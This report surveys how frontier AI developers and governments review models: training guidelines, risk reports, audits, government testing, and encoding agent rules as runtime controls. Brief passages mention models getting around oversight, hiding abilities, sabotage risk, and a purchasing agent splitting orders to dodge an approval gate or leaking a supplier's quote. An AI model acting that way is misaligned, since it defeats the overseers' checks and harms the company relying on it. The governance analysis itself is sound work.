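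As written, this is a stronger check than the 2025 arrangement. The Safety Advisory Group could only recommend, but under the guidelines the head of safety can stop a run even if every other reviewer wants it to continue. The dissent report gives somebody the job of finding faults, so a doubtful employee doesn't have to volunteer. Still, all the reviewers 卜 lists are senior employees, and the research leaders among them have reasons to want the run finished.

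The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Separate stage reviews cover both kinds of deployment. The guidelines also leave out pre-training.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers have not dealt with before. In September the company was reportedly already putting the recommendations into practice, and in November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. An AI safety case may therefore be much less complete than one for a nuclear plant.

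### The 2025 thresholds and their revision

The *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements mainly on a model's capabilities. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by automating entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls while it develops the model and put safeguards in place before deployment.

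The Critical threshold covers dangers without precedent. A model would reach it if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At this level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. It has not yet specified safeguards that would meet the standard, and until it does, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

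The High threshold covers some internal use as well as release. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model with High biological capability, the safeguards against misuse apply only before external deployment. OpenAI was therefore already treating some use by its own staff as a risk in 2025, but only for certain capabilities.

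The September 2026 guidelines require documentation for every frontier reinforcement-learning run, whatever the model's measured level, whereas the 2025 framework's strictest duties during development begin once the company concludes that a model has reached Critical. The newer approach is safer if capabilities rise quickly, because the company doesn't have to notice that the model has crossed a threshold before it starts to examine the run. It also takes more work, since some runs that pose little danger will need the same paperwork.

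In May 2026, OpenAI still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined years earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, Infosecurity Magazine reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

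OpenAI has since published two parts of its new approach, the training guidelines in September and the stage reviews in November. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the training practices, and in mid-November Kumari still described OpenAI's tests as part of the *Preparedness Framework*. For now, anyone who wants to know which check applies to an OpenAI model has to read several documents together.

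The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, makes more cautious promises. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it updates a model. Because SB 53 makes these promises binding, OpenAI has a reason to put its firmest commitments elsewhere.

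### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds and more on written arguments about risk. Its earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in 2026 but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

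Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument has some force, but any developer could use it to justify continuing, however dangerous its own model. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

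The main document in the new system is the Risk Report. It covers the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, the safeguards against that harm, and whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can challenge a particular claim instead of accepting or rejecting a general assurance. The report also describes a review before internal deployment and includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

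Anthropic turned to sabotage risk reports partly because its thresholds had become hard to apply. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than the company would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Showing that a new model is more capable than an old one is easier than showing that it can't do a researcher's job.

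The companies also define similar dangers differently. One of OpenAI's measures of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold of double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

Developers can also schedule evaluations by date, although deadlines can encourage rushed work. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and used the extra time to improve them. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes a waiting period that the company added in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on more capable models.

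The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Early-warning tests show when a model may be approaching one. If a model has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case before launching it externally. This version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research. According to Kumari, Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming by specialist teams for Gemini, its main family of models.

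| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), training guidelines (September 2026) and stage reviews (November 2026) | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
| What triggers a check | A frontier reinforcement-learning run, a move to the next stage, or signs of a new capability level | A regular Risk Report, an important change in a model's risk, or internal deployment | Regular testing, or signs that a model is near a critical level |
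| Who performs it | Company staff, sometimes with outside experts | Company staff, with outside review of some Risk Reports | Company staff, including specialist red teams |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; senior reviewers can each veto a training run | The company | Internal governance bodies |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, as a separate stage | Yes, with a review beforehand | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research levels |

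Anthropic also has an oversight body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers do not include a veto over a model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' frameworks commonly include a schedule for evaluations, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. The three companies here fit that pattern, but the same model could require a review at one and not at another. For example, a modestly more capable model might need a new safety case at OpenAI because it came from a frontier training run, but not at Google DeepMind if it remained below every critical level.

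### Developers as judges of their own work

In all these arrangements, the company that wants to use or sell the model also decides whether it is safe enough. The people who interpret an unclear result have a reason to go ahead, like the builders at the invented firm Alder. This matters even if they are honest, because a review without a fixed pass mark gives them many chances to settle a doubt in the model's favour.

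In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and a separate policy for its own purposes. Thezvi thinks the reports are useful only as long as companies respect their spirit. But they often reveal facts that are alarming or that embarrass the developers, which suggests they are not merely publicity.

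California's attorney general alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is right, additional internal reviews will achieve little, because the same culture will shape how people conduct them.

Developers reply that competition can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in the same practices. This may well work for visible commitments, such as publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to affect how strictly a committee interprets a borderline result, because job applicants never see that.

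OpenAI's dissent reports and individual vetoes also make it harder for one enthusiastic team to approve its own run. But both checks operate within the company, which still has an interest in the result.

The developers also accept much of the objection. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". His proposed law would require developers to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and would let regulators block either step. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Both companies still run the reviews, and without such a law, the developer still makes the final decision on whether to continue a training run or release a model.

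## Checks carried out by people independent of the builders

Honest builders also have blind spots. A team that never thought of a kind of misuse won't write a test for it, and probably won't notice the omission when it reviews its own tests. Outsiders start from different assumptions, so they may notice what the team missed. Builders who expect an outsider's questions may also prepare better, because they have to justify choices their colleagues would take for granted.

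Independent checkers know less about the system than its builders do, and may have to rely on the builders' explanations. Independence is a matter of degree. A colleague from another team would satisfy NIST's wording on independent assessors, but has the same chief executive as the builders. An outside firm has its own management, but the developer may be paying it. Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees, though politicians can put pressure on them.

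### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide these duties according to the three lines model, which comes from the auditing profession. The first line does the work and manages its risks day to day. The second line consists of risk, security and compliance specialists, who set limits and challenge the first line's judgements. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits.

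Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model that can run code on customers' computers. It could divide the checks like this:

| | Before training | In the weeks before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: training and product teams | Plan the tests and safeguards | Run the tests, fix faults and ask for permission to release | Monitor the model and report incidents and changes |
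| Second line: risk and safety staff | Agree the pass marks and list the changes that require a new test | Repeat some tests, attack the safeguards, and approve or block the release | Check that each update went through the agreed tests |
| Third line: internal audit | Examine whether the release procedure is sound | Step in only if the board asks for an urgent review | Trace the records of several releases and report to the board |

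The auditors have no vote on the release, because if they did, they would later have to audit their own decision. Internal audit therefore can't replace a second line that can stop a release. The risk staff in this example have that power, but in many companies risk staff only advise, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did under the 2025 framework.

The auditors come in later. In March, for example, they might discover that the product team released a January update based on a test of the previous version. They can't undo that release, but they can tell the board that nobody checks whether the released version is the one that was tested. The risk staff can then add that check to the procedure before the next update.

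### Internal audit at frontier developers

Companies have used internal audit since the 1930s, but its use for AI is recent. In 2020 Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a company's own auditors follow an algorithm through development and check it against the company's ethical principles before launch. Jonas Schuett was later among the first to argue that internal audit should cover a developer's organisational risks as well as its models.

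Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn this idea into a set of practical choices. They distinguish three levels at which auditors can work:

- **Model:** auditors examine whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attack. These audits cost the most, and their findings go out of date fastest.
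- **System:** auditors examine access controls, logs, monitoring, the response to incidents and the protection of the model's weights. Much of this is ordinary IT auditing.
- **Governance:** auditors examine who approves releases, how staff escalate concerns and whether the board gets the information it needs. These audits are the cheapest, and their findings last longest.

A developer that chose only the cheapest level of audit could be badly misled. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known security flaws. A governance audit might have approved the documents without finding the flaws, which an auditor could have found by checking the servers.

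The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can work within its secure systems, while outsiders add technical skills and credibility. Auditors who come from the company's safety teams may end up checking controls they designed. A cooling-off period, during which they can't audit their former team, reduces that problem.

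Auditors also need access to information. The paper lists four kinds: organisation charts and policies; internal reports; staff interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs, code and test results. The company can reserve the most sensitive material for its internal auditors, or for the chief audit executive alone. But an auditor who can't see the evidence has to trust the company's account of it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence.

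Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the baseline for high-risk areas. They suggest quarterly or half-yearly audits after serious incidents and for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews for dangers that the annual plan did not foresee. Software can also check some controls continuously. Auditors should revisit the plan during the year, because risks can change quickly. For example, in August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later, it disclosed a campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work.

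According to the paper, developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a developer could release roughly three between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases. Annual audits are therefore suitable for checking whether a release procedure works, but a developer can't rely on them to catch a fault in a particular model. The proposal draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, not on a trial at an AI developer.

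### Third-party audits, and how they differ from tests

An internal auditor still works for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, with secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

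Testing a model and auditing its developer are different jobs. A tester might give the model 200 hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An auditor would check whether the developer ran that test on the version it released, set the pass mark beforehand and showed the result to the person who approved the release.

A company may skip its own review and still release a harmless model, but its next model may not be harmless. A company may also follow its procedure exactly and still release a faulty model because the procedure didn't include the right test. For example, an audit that only compared OpenAI's GPT-4o update with the company's launch rules at the time might have found nothing wrong. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and to judge companies against industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

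They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where auditors see more internal information and examine the company more broadly. Auditors at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The levels are useful because companies could advertise an "independent audit" whether the auditor had interviewed staff and read internal records or had only tested a finished product.

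Each audit finding would also list the assumptions it depends on and would expire automatically if any of them stopped being true.

Some lawmakers want to make outside checks compulsory. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). The proposals in Congress have not become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI supports the bill. Embedded evaluators could see problems during training that an annual auditor would find only months later, but they would need protection against gradually adopting the staff's way of thinking.

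### Government testing before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some frontier models before the public can use them. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, examining what the models could do in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and software development. Governments have an advantage in this testing because they hold secret information about weapons and attacks that private auditors usually can't see.

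The US government extended this testing in 2026. In May it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CGTN (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that President Trump signed an order in June setting a 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary reviews. The finished framework covers models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The blogger Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release and that the threshold for testing is classified.

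In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models qualify or what happens after a bad result. Participation is also voluntary for companies.

The US testing centre is in a weak position. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre that has no permanent head and no longer publishes its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could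 soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more money and influence. If the centre resumed publishing its reports, outsiders could judge whether the findings had been softened.

Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation. A parliamentary committee has since recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Neither plan is law yet. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to allow some independent testing under an international declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

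### The proposed standards body and the White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan follows a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other companies on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

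The companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They are now going ahead without it and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

The journalist 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned body would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. In September the companies had not decided who would lead it, or whether it would test models itself or leave testing to the government's centre. They did not expect Meta and many open-weight developers to be part of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body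 will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. No such agency would oversee the planned AI body, so the companies could relax a standard that became inconvenient. The body could still develop common definitions and test methods, which would make developers' results easier to compare.

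Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord includes internal checks, an external auditor and a board committee. These layers resemble the three lines model, except that the auditor comes from outside the company. The accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*, so a different auditor could check each company in a different way.

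On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and each aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may be hired a month before the standards they need are in place. That would be useful if they helped make the standards testable, but the companies could also write standards they already know they can meet.

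### What developers had promised by late 2025

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, checked how many safeguards twelve companies had committed to in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work.

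The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall was not due to unsolved technical problems. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%.

The scores for independent oversight were especially low. Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion of having a dedicated executive risk officer, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

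These figures measure published commitments, not practice. A company might employ good auditors without mentioning them in its framework, or promise an audit and then not carry it out. The scoring also involved judgement, and recorded whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. But an outsider can't hold a company to a safeguard it never promised, so the gaps matter even if practice is better.

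At least two of the frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added its training guidelines and stage reviews. These changes could raise some scores and lower others, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how these two companies rank now.

### Secrecy, delay, expertise and payment

Developers reasonably worry that an auditor could leak trade secrets or give attackers a route to a model's weights. Gomez and colleagues rate this risk as high when a company outsources its whole audit. However, companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An auditor can read records on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and doesn't need a copy of the weights to find out who approved a release.

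Secrecy rules can also discourage staff from talking to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. A contract that specified what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and let employees know what they are allowed to say.

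Audits can also slow a company down. If a full audit had to finish before every release, it could delay urgent repairs as well as new products, and staff who answer auditors' questions have less time for safety work. The solution is to audit different things on different schedules. An auditor can examine the release procedure once a year, software can monitor changes every day, and a new model or a serious incident can trigger a closer review. Many developers already spend some of this time on outside testing before a release. A thorough test of a dangerous new ability will still take time, and that delay may be worth it.

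The shortage of experts is harder to solve. A few small groups, mostly nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do much of the outside testing. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and would let auditing organisations pool their specialists. Ordinary IT and governance auditors can also do a good share of the work. But few people can test whether a frontier model is hiding an ability, and many of them work for the developers. Strict cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent but reduce the number available, at least for a few years. Governments could pay to train more auditors.

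An auditor whose income depends on the developer may hesitate to report problems, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Developers could, for example, all pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, so that no company could dismiss its auditor for a harsh report.

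Financial auditing suggests that it is acceptable for companies to pay their own auditors if somebody supervises those auditors. US companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created a separate board to inspect and discipline those firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

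## Which requirements can become automatic rules, and where the others belong

Software can enforce "a person approves every purchase above EUR 5,000" almost word for word. It can't do the same with "the company ranks suppliers fairly", because someone first has to decide what fair means. Supporters of automated checks and of human review disagree partly about how many safety requirements resemble the approval rule rather than the fairness rule.

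*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding where each requirement belongs. It uses both requirements as examples, applying them to an AI agent that buys supplies for a company, like the one in Koch's work with Wellbrock.

### Koch's five steps

1. Extract the objective from a standard, a law or a company policy.
2. Rewrite it as a tuple, a fixed list of seven items.
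3. Score how well software could enforce it at runtime.
4. Assign it to one or more layers of control.
5. Name the evidence the control will produce and the person or team answerable for it.

Koch writes the tuple as:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the approval rule, a company could fill it in like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The purchasing agent, for the employee who made the request |
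| x | Action | Sending a purchase order |
| r | Resource or outside effect | Company money, committed to a supplier |
| φ | Condition | The order exceeds EUR 5,000 and has no valid approval |
| δ | Decision | Escalate: hold the order and ask a manager |
| ε | Evidence | Proof of approval, the requester's identity and the time, in a log that nobody can alter |
| o | Owner | The head of procurement |

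The threshold and the evidence come from Koch, while the manager and the head of procurement are illustrative. The decision can be to allow, deny, rewrite, escalate or only log the action. The tuple is useful mainly because an empty row is easy to spot, and a team that can't fill in the condition doesn't have a rule yet.

In the third step, Koch scores the requirement on six criteria:

| Criterion | Suits a runtime rule | Suits another kind of control |
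|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must prevent the harm before the action | People can judge the harm mainly afterwards |
| Observability before the action | Software can see the facts it needs | Important context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy of the rule | The rule is crisp | The rule needs open-ended interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
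| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Clarity of evidence | Logs show clearly what happened and who did it | The evidence is ambiguous |

Koch gives no weights or pass mark, so the score is a matter of judgment. Any interruption a rule causes must also be tolerable in practice, which the six criteria don't cover. A rule that froze every order for a day would fail for that reason, even if it were clearly defined.

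Koch and Wellbrock reduce the scoring to four yes-or-no questions. Can software observe the event in time (O)? Is the rule clear enough to automate (D)? Can the software intervene early enough without defeating the task (T)? Could someone reconstruct the event from records (A)? They combine the answers as follows:

runtime candidate if O and D and T

audit first if A and not (O and D and T)

If a requirement fails on D or T, they often regard it as a runtime rule in the wrong place rather than a failed rule. The company should then move it elsewhere instead of writing increasingly complex code for it.

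Koch's fourth step places requirements in four layers. The governance layer holds intent, thresholds and exceptions. The design layer limits what the agent can reach. The runtime layer checks actions as they happen, and the assurance layer covers audits, incident reviews and monitoring over time. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

### The purchasing agent's five requirements

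| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime rule | Where Koch places it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Design and runtime | Signed record of the supplier lookup, the decision and the order |
| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | High | Runtime | Proof of approval, identity, time |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design and runtime | Permissions issued, access logs, refused actions |
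| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design, audit and human review | Audit reports, explanations, list of exceptions |
| Someone can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Runtime and assurance | Full record of actions, inputs and results |

The rule on approved suppliers scores well on every criterion. Software can check the supplier against the list before the order goes out, a supplier is either on the list or not, and an order is hard to withdraw once the supplier has acted on it. Koch would also restrict the directory the agent searches, so that the agent rarely comes across an unapproved supplier.

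An agent's access to other systems can be limited mostly through system design. If the agent has no password for the payroll system, it doesn't need a rule against opening payroll files. Someone still has to decide which systems the agent needs, which may be why Koch rates this requirement a little lower.

The record-keeping requirement has two parts. Software must record each action as it happens, because nobody can recover a missing record later. Someone must then check that the record is complete, which they can only do by trying to replay the action. Koch and Wellbrock list what such a record needs, including the policy version, the state of the budget at the time, the exact order and the supplier's order number.

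The approval rule is the clearest candidate for a gate, but the version in the tuple has a loophole. The agent could split a EUR 9,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,500, and neither would need approval. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that a gate can close this kind of loophole by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. The condition then becomes:

amount already ordered from this supplier today + new order > EUR 5,000

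Ray also proves that a gate that can only allow, block or replace an action before it happens can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up at a specific action. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could always still come later. A company could add a deadline, such as one week, but an overdue confirmation would reveal the problem only after the money had gone.

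A person's approval has limits too. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent may already have broken a rule before it requests approval. It might have shown one supplier's confidential quote to another to get a better price, and a manager who sees only the final order would approve that order. The approval step therefore needs a rule about what the approver sees, as well as one about when to ask.

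### Why fair ranking needs several controls

Fair supplier ranking scores low because nobody can judge fairness from a single order. An agent that picks a large supplier over a small one may have had a good reason, so a bias becomes visible only across many comparable choices.

Song, Park and colleagues measured such a bias in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026). They gave 12 AI models 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or academic papers, and compared items from different websites that met the same requirements. They rotated the order of the search results so that position could not explain the models' choices. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others.

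The bias was often strong enough to make the models choose the worse item. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the models chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median, compared with 2% when the websites were reversed. The figures may differ for corporate purchasing, but a company would be unwise to assume that its agent has no such bias.

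The experiment also suggests measures for each of Koch's layers. At the design stage, the company could hide suppliers' names while the agent ranks their quotes, since hiding the source weakened the preference. It could also make sure each quote contains the same kinds of information, because the models partly filled gaps with preconceptions about the source. Auditors could repeat the matched comparison every few months. People would still have to handle complaints from suppliers and decide whether, for example, favouring local firms is fair.

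### How many requirements software can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues provide the best available count in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which covers the written rules for three AI agents: a customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Fixed program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%). The share was 17 of 18 for the car assistant but only 34 of 57 for the medical one.

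Most of these rules needed only simple code, such as a check that a customer owns a ticket before the agent cancels it. When the agents had the rules only as written instructions, they broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements: the agent's tone, a ban on invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and rules that depend on common sense. Hong and colleagues suggest using another AI model as a judge for these, which reduces violations but can't rule them out.

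The 74% is probably too high for requirements in general. Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found that only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify. They drew two of their three cases from those seven. For the third, a medical assistant, they had AI models write precise rules. The figure therefore describes requirements that somebody had already made specific. A company that starts from "AI systems are safe and fair" will be able to turn much less into automatic rules. However, Hong and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound for the rules they examined, because other kinds of code might enforce more of them.

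### Whether a narrow rule can replace a broad duty

Critics of automated compliance say that companies will replace a duty with whatever part of it is easy to check. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a customer-service agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can't reliably detect an explicit request, but it can block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it denies compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

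The purchasing company could do the same with fairness by requiring the agent to compare at least three quotes. The agent could follow this rule and still favour one supplier in its ranking, while the company reported full compliance. The critics are right in this case, and automation makes the problem worse because a list of passed checks looks more convincing than an admission that fairness hasn't been assessed.

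Koch recognises the danger and would test each translated control for policy fidelity, or whether it keeps the meaning of the original objective. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits a similar test into coverage, which means that the rules represent every relevant requirement, and faithfulness, which means that the requirement behind each rule justifies it. The three-quotes rule might pass on faithfulness, since comparing quotes helps fairness, but it clearly fails on coverage.

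One way to catch such failures is to give an AI model only the finished rule, have it describe the rule in plain language, and compare that description with the original requirement. If the description is "the agent compares three quotes" and the requirement was "the ranking is fair", the rule does not capture the requirement. The check is less reliable when a model also makes the comparison, because two models can share a misreading. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to turn policies into rules, also warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

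The best protection is to keep the original duty in force after writing the rule. The company would list which parts of the duty the rule covers and assign the rest to an audit or a named reviewer. The three-quotes rule would then be a minimum, and the fairness audit would be marked unfinished until someone completed it. The company would still need narrow rules, because a broad duty can't block anything without a rule to enforce it.

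### From a proposed use to engineering requirements

Koch starts from a requirement that already exists. A company that has only an idea for an agent has to work out its requirements first. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a method for this earlier step and cite Koch's as a close antecedent. For each objective, obligation or serious risk, a team does the following:

1. State the outcome it needs.
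2. Specify what it must demonstrate before relying on the agent, what it must restrict during operation, and what evidence it must keep.
3. Identify the technical capabilities this takes.
4. Set acceptance criteria, owners and a place in the system for each capability.
5. Assess the tools it has and record the gaps.

Their example is a fictional bank assistant that explains customers' bills and helps pay them. One risk is that the assistant pays the wrong person or pays twice, so before release, engineers test what happens if someone alters a payment after the customer has approved it, or if the connection fails halfway through. Once the assistant is in use, each approval is valid only for an exact payee, amount, currency and date, and a separate service checks these details before the money moves. The bank keeps the proposal, the approval and the final transaction as linked records.

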